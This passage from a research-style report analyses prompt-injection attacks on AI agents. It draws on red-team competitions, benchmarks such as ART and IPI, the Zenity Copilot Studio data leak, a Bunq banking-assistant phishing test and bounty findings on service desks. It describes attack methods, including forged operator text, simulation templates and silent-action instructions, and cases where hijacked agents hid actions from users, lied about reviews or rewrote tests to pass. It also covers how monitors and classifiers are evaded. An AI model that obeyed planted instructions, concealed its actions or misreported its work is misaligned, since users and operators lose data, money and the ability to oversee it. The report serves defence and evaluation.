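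Paid competitors also try harder than most customers, so none of these rates predicts how often an ordinary conversation will go wrong. But the prizes averaged less than $3 per success, and a thief could expect to earn more than that from a redirected refund. The ranking also counted unique breaks, so participants gained little by repeating an attack that worked, while their failed attempts to find one lowered the success rate. Someone who already had a working attack would probably succeed much more often than 3.4 per cent of the time.

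### A benchmark made of attacks that had worked

Zou and colleagues built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from the successful submissions. They used a stricter language-model judge to remove doubtful successes, then selected up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This gave them 4,700 attacks, close to the maximum of 4,840 for 22 models and 44 scenarios.

They then replayed the attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. In a replay, the software gives the model the recorded conversation up to the attacker's last message and lets it continue. If the original attack took several messages, the conversation includes earlier replies that a different model wrote. No attacker is present to respond to what the new model does.

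Each replay counts as one query. The researchers measured the share of scenarios in which a model broke its policy at least once within a given number of queries. With one query, the models failed in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios. With ten, most models failed in nearly all scenarios, and after a hundred, very few scenarios remained without a violation.

These rates are far higher than the competition's 3.4 per cent because Zou and colleagues selected attacks that had already worked. They indicate how often someone with a collection of proven attacks could succeed. That is a realistic threat because attackers can share what works. The rates are a poor guide to how often someone starting from nothing would succeed.

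The selection also makes the result at 100 queries less impressive than it looks. The benchmark has about 107 attacks per scenario, and for a model that was in the competition, up to five of them had already broken that model in that scenario. Trying 100 of the 107 would almost certainly include at least one of those, so near-total failure was almost guaranteed.

The result at ten queries is better evidence, because ten attacks drawn at random would include one of the five only about 39 per cent of the time, and most models still failed in nearly every scenario. None of the attacks came from Gemini 2.5 Pro or o4-mini, yet both were also highly vulnerable.

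### Attacks that work on several models

The most common types of attack imitated the operator's instructions, imitated the model's own reasoning, or made it look as if the session had restarted under new conditions. All three disguise the attacker's words as text from a more trusted source, which fits the evidence from Ye and colleagues that models identify the source of a text largely by its style.

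Some attacks needed little adjustment between scenarios. Zou and colleagues describe a single-message template in which the attacker changes only the harmful request. It succeeded in 58 per cent of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker using it doesn't need much skill or an understanding of each agent's policy.

Some attacks found on one model also worked on another. In his talk, Zou puts this transfer rate at 15 to 50 per cent, depending on the model. Transfer was especially common between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If an operator uses one of them to check the other's tool calls, the same attack may therefore work on both.

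Attacks that broke the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too. The later competition that CAISI helped to analyse had a similar result. Gray Swan re-ran 2,679 successful attacks from it, and those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other 12 models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. NIST reports that attacks on weak models were much less likely to work on strong ones. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do best to develop attacks against the most resistant model available.

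### Capability and reasoning time

More capable models were somewhat harder to attack in 2025, but the link was weak. Zou and colleagues compared the models' vulnerability to transferred attacks with their scores on a test of graduate-level science. The models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities, but attacks succeeded at substantially different rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and more capable, yet participants attacked it successfully in 2.58 per cent of chats, compared with 2.41 per cent for GPT-4o. A model's release date also made little or no difference.

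Extra reasoning did not reliably help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell from 1.61 to 1.47 per cent with reasoning switched on, but o3-mini's rose from 4.23 to 4.75 per cent at its higher reasoning setting. Longer reasoning can help a model detect an attack, but it can also lead the model to accept a false premise.

The developer seems to have mattered more than the model's capability. Four of the five models with the lowest attack success rates were Anthropic's, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model. This suggests that training against manipulation can make a model more resistant without making it more capable. An operator that buys a more capable model for its service desk may therefore not get a safer one.

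### What developers have published since

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's November 2025 report on its tests of the model, includes results on a version of the ART benchmark limited to attacks that had transferred especially well. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92 per cent.

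If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts per scenario would have broken about 99 per cent of the scenarios. They broke 63 per cent, so over a third resisted every attempt. This is a clear improvement on the models of early 2025, although the benchmark versions differ. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also co-sponsored the competition and, as sponsors, received all of the attacks, so they could have prepared their newer models for this kind of test.

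In 2026 Anthropic replaced ART with Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which uses attacks from later public competitions, including the one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. IPI contains no direct manipulation. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July results, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the September results. The table shows an attacker's percentage chance of succeeding at least once within the stated number of attempts.

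| Published | Benchmark | Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | ART | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 33.6 | – | 63 |
| July 2026 | IPI | Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 2.0 | – |
| July 2026 | IPI | Muse Spark | – | – | 16.5 | – |
| July 2026 | IPI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | – | 20.0 | – |
| September 2026 | IPI, enlarged | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | – |
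| September 2026 | IPI, enlarged | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | – |
| September 2026 | IPI, enlarged | Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2 | – |

Figures are comparable only if they come from the same version of a benchmark and the same number of attempts. For example, the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0 per cent in July to 4.8 per cent in September. Between those months, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and began requiring outside testers to leave on its classifiers, which block dangerous requests. Comparing July's figure for Opus 5 with September's for Fable 5.1 would make the newer model seem about twice as resistant, but the difference was nearly fivefold in the September test, which covered both models.

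Within one version, failure rates differ widely between developers. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol failed more often on a single attempt than Opus 5 did within 15 attempts. In September, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result among models from developers other than Anthropic, and most of the rest of that group failed between 24 and 53 per cent of the time within 15 attempts.

These comparisons are also imperfect. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protection against prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may include such protection, and this would tend to favour Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic also leaves out models that the competitions targeted, because attacks written for a particular model make it look worse than models that were not targeted.

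The GPT and Gemini figures here come from Gray Swan's tests and were published in Anthropic's system cards or in coverage of them. In February 2026, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only AI developer publishing such figures. Buyers who want to compare developers' results by number of attempts must therefore rely largely on figures that Anthropic, one of the competitors, chose to publish.

### Gray Swan's commercial interests

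Gray Swan profits from this subject in two ways. It sells Cygnal, a product that blocks attacks, which it trained on attacks that reliably work against the latest models. Alarming results help to sell Cygnal. Gray Swan also sells evaluations to AI developers, and *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* promises them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Those customers might prefer reassuring results.

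This is a reason to look closely at how Gray Swan presents its results, but a weak reason to doubt that the violations happened. UK AISI decided the final appeals, and the AI companies that helped pay for the competition had no interest in making their own models look bad. The research conference NeurIPS also accepted Zou and colleagues' paper. However, their conclusion emphasises success rates near 100 per cent, which depend on many attempts with selected attacks, rather than the 3.4 per cent from the competition.

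### Tests with attackers that improve

ART and IPI both use fixed lists of attacks, which can make a model look safer than it is, as CAISI's test showed. Tests that allow attackers only one message have another limitation. *Proprietary Problems*, by Cisco's Conley and Chang (2026), reports that models rank differently when attackers can continue the conversation.

Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from models' responses. In coding tasks, Shade broke Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 70 per cent of scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 10 per cent within 200 attempts per scenario, with both models using extended reasoning. Because both faced the same test, the lower rate for Opus 4.5 is good evidence of progress.

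Results from different versions of Shade are much harder to compare. Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning resisted every attack in tests where the agent operates a computer through its graphical interface, so Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. Three months later, according to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 without extra safeguards failed on 17.8 per cent of single attempts in this kind of test, and in 78.6 per cent of cases within 200 attempts. The attacker had probably improved, so these figures don't show that the newer model was weaker.

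The gap between fixed and improving attacks is just as wide for Fable 5.1. In the coding part of the IPI benchmark, attackers succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. A new version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios, succeeded in 57 per cent of its attempts and broke 38 of 40 coding scenarios at least once within 200 attempts. When Anthropic switched on its probes, which inspect the output of tools for hidden instructions, the share of successful attempts fell to 13 per cent, but Shade still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios.

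Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong, because real attackers don't usually know the exact task in advance and risk detection if they keep trying. That reasoning is fair when a stranger sends one email to an unfamiliar company, but less reassuring when an attacker can copy a widely sold agent's setup and practise on it in private.

All of Shade's successes against Fable 5.1 in that test came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's classifier passes a request to Opus 4.8 when it flags the request as possibly involving a cyberattack, and it did this with about 64 per cent of requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, which Fable 5.1 might not have resisted as well. In this setting, an operator who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection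 would still have had most requests handled by a model that is easier to hijack.

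## The competition on attacks the user does not see

In the public competition of spring 2025, an attack counted regardless of what the agent then told its user. At the end of that year, Gray Swan held another competition, limited to indirect prompt injection. Most attacks in it counted only if they achieved what researchers call concealment, meaning that the agent carried out the harmful action but showed no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

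*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. In it, 464 people made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2 per cent of attempts.

### A missed deadline

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains an email about a contract deadline and a marketing email from an attacker. The marketing email contains instructions for the agent to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. In a successful attack, the agent does both and gives the user an ordinary summary of the other emails.

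Every line of that summary may be true, so the user has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Marking the email as read also removes the unread marker that the user might have noticed. The user may learn of the attack only after the deadline.

Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resemble the agent's normal work. For example, email assistants often mark emails as read, so doing this doesn't look odd in itself.

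In other scenarios, the agent lies outright. A shopping assistant posts a one-star review instead of the five-star review the user asked for, then tells the user it posted five stars. A coding agent rewrites a software test so that it always passes, then claims the change makes the test more stable.

### Two judges

The tool judge is an ordinary program that checks whether the agent took the harmful action, for instance by comparing its tool calls with the expected one. The prompt judge is a language model that scores the agent's final turn from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always include concealment and may include whether the agent gave the user a false explanation. An attack must score above 7 on every criterion. The prompt judge ignores the agent's written reasoning, because developers rarely show it to users in raw form.

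Either judge can be misleading on its own. In one scenario, the user wanted a single pack of coffee, and planted text urged the agent to choose a three-pack. One agent ignored the text and chose the single pack. Its reply contained nothing suspicious, so it met the prompt judge's criteria, and only the tool judge showed that the attack had failed.

Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, two used only the prompt judge, and seven used only the tool judge. In those seven, an attack could succeed even if the agent reported it openly. In Gray Swan's announcement of the results, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) overlooks these scenarios and presents concealment as a condition of every success.

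### Harmful actions the success rate leaves out

Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack did not count as a success if the agent took the harmful action but its reply failed the prompt judge. Dziemian and colleagues also report how often the reply passed once a model had taken the action. Dividing the success rate by that share gives a rough estimate of how often each Claude model took the action, whether or not its reply passed.

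| Model | Took the harmful action | Share of those with a passing reply | Counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 16% | about 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 3% | 37% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2% | 24% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.5 therefore did what the attacker wanted about four times as often as its attack success rate suggests. In the cases not counted as successes, its reply gave something away or lacked the false explanation that some scenarios required. A revealing reply is useful if the user can still reverse the action, but the user cannot take back private files that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

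Even these estimates may be too low, because the judges scored only submitted attempts, and participants had little reason to submit an attempt in which the agent had disclosed what it had done.

Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models did best overall, but participants saw the models only under code names. The organisers shuffled these names for each person, so it would have been hard to spare or target a particular developer. More capable Claude models resisted attacks better, but across all 13 models the link between capability and resistance was weak and not statistically significant.

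Attacks succeeded in 4.82 per cent of attempts on agents that used tools such as email or shopping functions, 3.13 per cent on agents that operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and 2.51 per cent on coding agents. Coding agents may have looked safer partly because their scenarios used transcripts of real coding sessions, which probably resemble the models' safety training more closely. Three models could not process images and skipped the computer-use scenarios, so the averages cover different sets of models.

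An operator should not assume that the same order holds for its own model. Dziemian and colleagues write that tool use was the weakest setting for every model except Opus 4.5, which did worst at computer use, but their figures show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was also an exception, at 16.2 per cent for computer use and 8.9 per cent for tool use.

### The lowest rate and 13 failures

Attacks on Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5 per cent, yet participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. (The results by model leave out the other four scenarios, which belonged to a trial round.) A scenario counts as broken after a single success. Participants attacked Opus 4.5 about 12,000 times, so about 60 attacks succeeded, which is enough to account for the 13 broken scenarios.

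If participants had spread their attacks evenly, each of the 37 scenarios would have faced about 324 attempts. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt, the repeated-attempt formula predicts at least one successful attack in about 30 of them. Opus 4.5 failed in only 13, repeatedly in some, and withstood every attack in the other 24. Uneven effort may explain part of this difference, but the model was probably much weaker in some situations than in others. An operator would need to know which of these situations resemble its own agent's, and the average rate doesn't show that.

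Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 scenarios.

### Why the successes kept coming

For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Dziemian stresses that the increase showed no sign of levelling off.

The steady rise in successful attacks is less alarming than it sounds, because if each attempt has the same small chance of success, the total will rise in a straight line for as long as people keep trying. It would level off only if the attacks became less effective, for example after a repair to the model. The straight line does imply that a model that had withstood thousands of attempts was no better protected against the next one.

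It also counts successful attempts, which may far outnumber the weaknesses they exploit. The organisers removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but they counted a version with one word changed as new. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger number of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. The lines for several models steepened between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants were reusing an attack that worked. A count of scenarios broken for the first time would be better evidence of whether attackers were running out of ideas.

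Repetition also matters to developers because Gray Swan gave them the attacks on their own models to help them build defences. Zorz reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, so a larger collection isn't necessarily better training material.

### Transfer from strong models to weak ones

Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models, but the reverse was rare. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, worked on weaker models 25 to 64 per cent of the time, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 1 per cent of the time, and on Opus 4.5 almost never.

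Gray Swan used this asymmetry to decide what it could safely publish. It released 95 attacks on the Qwen model that had not worked on any closed model, and gave the full collection only to UK AISI and CAISI.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a weakness in how models in general follow instructions. That may be right, but there is also a simpler explanation. Participants could develop an attack on a weak model and then try it on a strong one, so many of the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 may already have worked on other models. The evidence about Opus 4.5 also comes from only 44 attacks.

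With minor changes, one attack template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It presents the conversation as a simulation, so that the planted text appears to have special authority. A single participant wrote all 63 versions of it in Gray Swan's collection. The versions are nearly identical, so a filter might easily learn to recognise them, but the competition could not test this because the organisers had asked developers to switch such filters off.

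### What the user, the log and the reasoning reveal

Most users read only the agent's final reply, and attackers try to control it. In about 44 per cent of attempts, the planted text included an instruction to act silently. Those attempts succeeded 3.0 per cent of the time, no better than average. An agent may leave the attacker's actions out of its reply without being told to, because a reply normally covers what the user asked about, not side actions such as marking emails as read.

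The record of tool calls contains much more, including, in the email case, the attacker's message and the call that marked the deadline email as read. Most agents let users open this record, but Dziemian and colleagues consider it too long and complex for people to inspect in practice. They don't test this on users, but a rough calculation supports it. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and an attacker causes one of them. A person who spent five seconds on each call would need about 14 hours to read them all. Software that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless calls would raise about 100 false alarms for that one attack.

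A patient reader could still miss it, because the call looks normal and the planted instruction is in text the agent read earlier. The omission from the summary is even harder to find, because leaving something out is not a tool call and so creates no entry. Someone would have to compare the summary with every email the agent had opened.

Operators could give users a more reliable account of an agent's changes by having ordinary software list them, instead of relying on the model to describe them. The user who wanted a five-star review would then see that the agent had posted one star. The list would help the user with the deadline less, because the email would be one of many the agent had marked as read.

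A model's written reasoning might reveal more than the log, since it can include the instruction the model is following or doubts about that instruction. The competition provides no evidence on this, and ten of the 13 models ran with reasoning switched off.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, Abdulhamid and colleagues, 2026), on an open model from Reflection AI, provides some related evidence. The developers altered prompts to try to change a model's behaviour and kept the questions on which the alteration reliably had an effect. They then measured how well a monitor could detect that effect from what the model wrote, using a score that also penalises false alarms. In a test of deference, the monitor scored about 0.90 on Beam and between 0.5 and 0.6 on GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size. It scored low on both models in a test of conformity.

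These tests did not involve planted instructions. But an injection is also text that changes what a model does, so a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning would probably catch some injections and miss others, depending on the model. The developers also note that longer outputs are often easier to monitor. This helps automated monitors, but longer outputs take people more time to read.

A monitor could instead examine the model's internal state, so that it would not have to rely on what the model writes. The classifiers described in the first section did this and predicted well which attacks would succeed. An alarm could in principle use the same signal, but Dziemian and colleagues leave open whether such methods would catch concealed attacks.

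### Catching the instruction before the agent acts

Concealed attacks are hard to find afterwards, so it is better to stop them earlier. The easiest way is to add a rule to the agent's instructions. Reflection's agent software includes a rule that the model should treat tool output as data and never as a source of new instructions. In a test based on AgentDojo, this rule cut the success rate of one attack from 43.4 to 1.1 per cent on the model Inkling 1T, and from 32.5 to 5.2 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B.

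In IBM's airline test, telling agents that the policy outranked the customer made hardly any difference. The rule about tool output may work better because it is simpler. An agent is supposed to take some instructions from a customer, but it can usually ignore any it finds in an email.

However, Reflection tested only one fixed attack, and warns that the results don't cover attackers who adapt. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, seldom succeeded against Beam on any one attempt, but with repeated attempts it could succeed in most scenarios. Gray Swan used different agent software, so this was not a test of Reflection's rule.

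Anthropic adds the probes mentioned in the previous section and, in some products, a classifier that blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Both are separate from the agent and do not depend on its final reply, so an attacker cannot evade them by making the agent leave the attack out of that reply. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results with and without these safeguards. The safeguarded runs used only the probes in the coding tests and both safeguards in the browser tests.

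| Test | Model | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 17.4% → 4.1% | 38 → 26 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5, reasoning on | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Browser | Mythos 5, reasoning on | 29.7% → 0% | 71 → 0 of 129 |
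| Browser | Opus 5, reasoning on | 3.7% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |

In coding, the probes stopped about three-quarters of the attempts on Opus 4.8 that would otherwise have succeeded, but an attacker who kept trying still succeeded in most scenarios. The browser results were much better, with no successes in 1,290 attempts. The two are not directly comparable, because the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and only ten in the browser. A true success rate of about 0.2 per cent could also have produced no successes in that many attempts.

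Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate with these figures. An operator would need one, because somebody will switch off a probe that often stops an agent from reading harmless emails.

### How closely the attacks resembled real ones

Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are when they have a single turn to respond. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote the planted text and knew which action they had to cause. An attacker emailing a stranger would not know what the user was about to ask or how the mailbox identified the deadline email.

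In other ways the competition was harder than a real attack. Participants controlled one fixed part of one document or message, could not see the full description of the agent's tools, and could not build on a partial success in a later turn. The success rates also include every failed experiment, and attacks already known to work succeed far more often. When Gray Swan replayed attacks against the same Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half worked again. A prepared attacker could therefore succeed against Opus 4.5 more often than the average rate of 0.5 per cent.

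The 0.5 per cent rate is also easy to exaggerate, because it applies only to inputs that contain an attack. Dziemian argues that it is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but an agent that reads a thousand emails, two of them hostile, would have about a 1 per cent chance of falling for at least one of the attacks.

It is also unclear how the rates would change with reasoning switched on. The organisers switched it off on most models to be fair to those that cannot reason. In the replays, 30 per cent of attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded with reasoning and 35 per cent without. In Anthropic's July results for Opus 4.8, reasoning cut the success rate of coding attacks from 17.4 to 7.0 per cent but raised that of browser attacks from 17.8 to 31.5 per cent.

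### Later rounds

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The first of these had 28 new scenarios, in which participants tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unintended payments. For the IPI benchmark, whose scores appear in the previous section, Anthropic selected 1,130 of the resulting attacks that had transferred well between models.

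Schneier on Security took those scores as a sign that developers are getting much better at blocking prompt injection in specific cases, even though preventing it in general is impossible. The scores differ widely between models, but they may include attacks that were not hidden from the user. Anthropic's description of the benchmark mentions the harmful actions but not concealment.

In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest competition so far, IPI Black. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and that Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. Participants now attack models that have their safeguards on, so the results should reflect the products people use better than the 2025 rates did.

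They will be harder to compare with the earlier results for the same reason. The attackers may also have changed. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical expertise than fooling chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. If success rates fall between rounds, the models may have improved, or some of the best attackers may have stopped taking part.

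## Service agents that gave away company records or sent email for strangers

The agents in Gray Swan's competitions worked with simulated tools, so a successful attack sent nothing to anyone. In early 2025, researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, attacked an agent they had built on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making agents without writing code. The agent could search a commercial customer database and send real email. It emailed customer records from the database to the researchers without any employee having to do anything.

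### An agent modelled on McKinsey's

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. When a client wrote to a shared inbox, the agent looked up earlier work for that client, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that consultant the details. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a "slimmed-down replica" of this agent, with four things connected to it:

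- an inbox, in which any new email set the agent to work
- a file listing which employee looked after each customer account
- a tool for looking up customer records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database
- a tool for sending email

None of this belonged to McKinsey. The file had about ten rows. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that the database was a Salesforce sandbox, a testing environment. The leaked records were therefore test data.

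The demonstration shows what an agent like this could do in early 2025. McKinsey's own agent might have behaved differently, because the researchers based their copy on a promotional video, which is unlikely to show every safeguard.

### How the records left

Unlike most assistants, this one started whenever an email arrived, so anyone who knew the address could start it and choose what it read. Security researchers call this kind of attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open a message or follow a link.

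The second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that the agent sent the researchers the whole account file and then full customer records from Salesforce. They had first emailed it instructions that made it reveal which files and tools it had, then used further emails to get the data. The message with the customer records held dozens of them, as many as would fit in one email, although the researchers describe this as leaking the company's entire customer database. An attacker could presumably get the rest by writing again, but each email would give the company another chance to notice.

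Zenity calls the attack an indirect prompt injection. That term fits if the agent's users are the employees it writes to, since a customer's email is then material the agent reads. But the customer also makes the request, so "direct manipulation" fits equally well. Either way, the operator had to assume that some people writing to a public address would be hostile.

Two limits in ordinary software would have helped. The agent's job was to email colleagues, so the email tool could have blocked addresses outside the company. The agent needed only one customer's records at a time, so the lookup tool could have returned only the records of the customer who had written. The first limit is much easier to build, because the second requires verifying who sent the email. Neither would stop a stranger from getting the agent to send employees a misleading message.

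Zenity Labs recommends listing the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. This is feasible for a consultancy with a few hundred clients, but not for a shop that wants to hear from new customers.

### Nothing between the model and its tools

Tamir Ishay Sharbat and Michael Bargury of Zenity presented the attack in August 2025 at Black Hat, a security conference. Sharbat explains in SC World's *Black Hat* (2025) that it worked because agents often have one filter for what comes in and another for what the model writes, "but there's no filter between the LLM and its tools".

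The agent sent the records out through an email tool rather than in a chat reply, where a filter on the model's replies might have caught them. A check on the email request could have compared the recipient's address with a list or counted the records in the message, without having to recognise the attacker's wording.

Bargury distinguished between soft boundaries, which an attacker can get around with the right wording, and hard boundaries, which hold whatever the attacker writes. His colleague Marina Simakov gave an example of a soft boundary in the coding tool Cursor, which refused to search for secret keys when she asked for them by name but found them when she called them something harmless.

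A filter between the model and its tools is also soft if it is another language model, because the same attack may deceive it. A rule that the agent can email only colleagues is hard if ordinary software enforces it.

Rich Harang of Nvidia gave developers a related rule at the same conference: "If the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it." By that rule, McKinsey-style routing is risky mainly because the agent can read every customer's records, even when it is helping only one customer.

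### Microsoft's fix

Zenity Labs reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. By Zenity's account, Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March, rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000 four days later as a reward for reporting the flaw. CX Today reports that Microsoft confirmed the original attack no longer worked.

Microsoft did not tell the researchers how the fix worked. The researchers' tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier that blocks suspicious text before it reaches the agent. If so, Microsoft strengthened the input filter without changing what the agent could do. The researchers predicted that other wordings would get through, but they published no working example.

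Later findings give their prediction some support. CSO Online (2026) reported in April that Capsule Security, another security company, had found new prompt-injection flaws in Copilot Studio and in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents. Attackers could use text entered in a form to make an agent send out customer data. This route differed from the one fixed in 2025, so the findings show that the fix didn't cover every route, but not that it had failed.

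Microsoft had changed its platform, but other companies responded differently to attacks from the same talk. In one attack, a stranger's support request could make Salesforce's Einstein assistant change customers' email addresses, so that later messages to them went to the attacker. *Pwn the Enterprise*, Bargury's summary of the talk, quotes a reply in which Salesforce said its engineers already knew about the problem and were working on it, but gave no date for a fix. Cursor's developers called an attack on their product "a known issue" and advised users to connect only to trusted content.

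Bargury also reported finding more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet, while SecurityWeek put the number at over 3,000. Both figures are counts of agents that a stranger can find, and many of these agents may have no customer records to leak or no way to send email.

Zenity sells protection for Copilot Studio, so it has an interest in alarming results. In its research post, it says agents "aren't safe by design (even if you build them just right)", but on a page selling that protection, it calls the agent in the demonstration "misconfigured" because untrusted people could reach an agent with privileged permissions. "Misconfigured" fits this case better, because whoever set up the agent gave strangers access to a tool that could read every record and another that could email anyone.

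*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), from Office 365 for IT Pros, which had less of a stake in the demonstration, also calls the report sobering. The article expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped.

### A bank transfer of two cents

Bunq, the bank in the Dutch dispute over a savings account, has an AI assistant that answers questions about customers' transactions. The sender of each transfer writes its description. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test in which a €0.02 transfer had instructions planted in its description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and showed a fake request to log in again.

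Bunq filtered incoming text, but the planted description looked too much like ordinary transaction data for the filter to catch it. Bunq did not check what the assistant could tell customers in the bank's name. Output is easier to control, because a bank can decide that its assistant never needs to ask for login details. In a version of the post that leaves out Bunq's name, Blue41 recommends that assistants not freely generate links or request credentials.

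This was a controlled demonstration, and nobody lost money. The assistant only displayed a message, so a real attack would work only if the customer acted on it, as Moffatt acted on the Air Canada chatbot's answer. But a customer has less reason to doubt a message inside the bank's own app than an email from a stranger, and this message could mention real transactions. Targeting a million customers would cost only €20,000, although the attacker would need their account numbers, and each transfer would leave a record of the account that sent it.

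Vissers and Van hamme write that they and Bunq together confirmed that the fix worked, but they do not say which of the suggested measures the bank adopted. Their company, Blue41, sells software that monitors agents' behaviour, and the post recommends such monitoring.

### Service desks that did not check who was asking

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, looked for flaws in service agents that companies were already using. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that the work earned over $50,000 in bounties in a few weekends. De Ceukelaire presented it in 2026 at DEF CON, a hacking conference. The table lists some of the missing checks and what happened as a result.

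| Missing check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Whether an email came from the account's owner | The agent sent the owner's private data to someone else, or sent the owner a phishing email from the company's support address |
| Whether all parts of the system took an email address to mean the same account | A person who had proved their own identity received another customer's profile |
| Whether every guess at a login code counted against the same account | The attacker got more guesses than the limit allowed |
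| Whether an approval quoted in an email was genuine | The agent treated a $4,200 refund as already approved |
| Whether text on the company's website was official | The agent offered a discount code that a visitor had made up |

The first three failures could happen even to an agent that never obeyed a planted instruction. If the software identifies an email as coming from a customer, the model has no reason to refuse the sender's request for a billing statement. The remedy, as in the Andon case where customers copied an employee's display name, is for the software to give the model the sender's verified account.

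The forged approval is closer to Katherine Long's trick on the newsroom's vending agent, and here too the remedy is to check a source the customer cannot edit. A refund tool could look for the approval in the company's own records and ignore any claim of approval in the email.

Human review may not catch these attacks either. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe emails that show one message to a human reviewer and another to the agent, so an employee might approve a harmless-looking request while the agent acts on a different one. Human reviewers at Andon stopped the sale of $5 MacBooks, but they could see what the agent was about to buy. Review is safer if people approve the proposed tool call, including its amount and recipient, and not just the email that led to it.

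The bounties are decent evidence that companies accepted at least some of these flaws as real. However, the post names few of the companies, doesn't match the payments to the findings, and presents some examples as what could happen without safeguards. One report, about the assistant in Google's Chrome browser, ended with the status "Won't Fix". Intigriti also makes its money from companies that pay for this kind of testing.

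### Slack agents with too much authority

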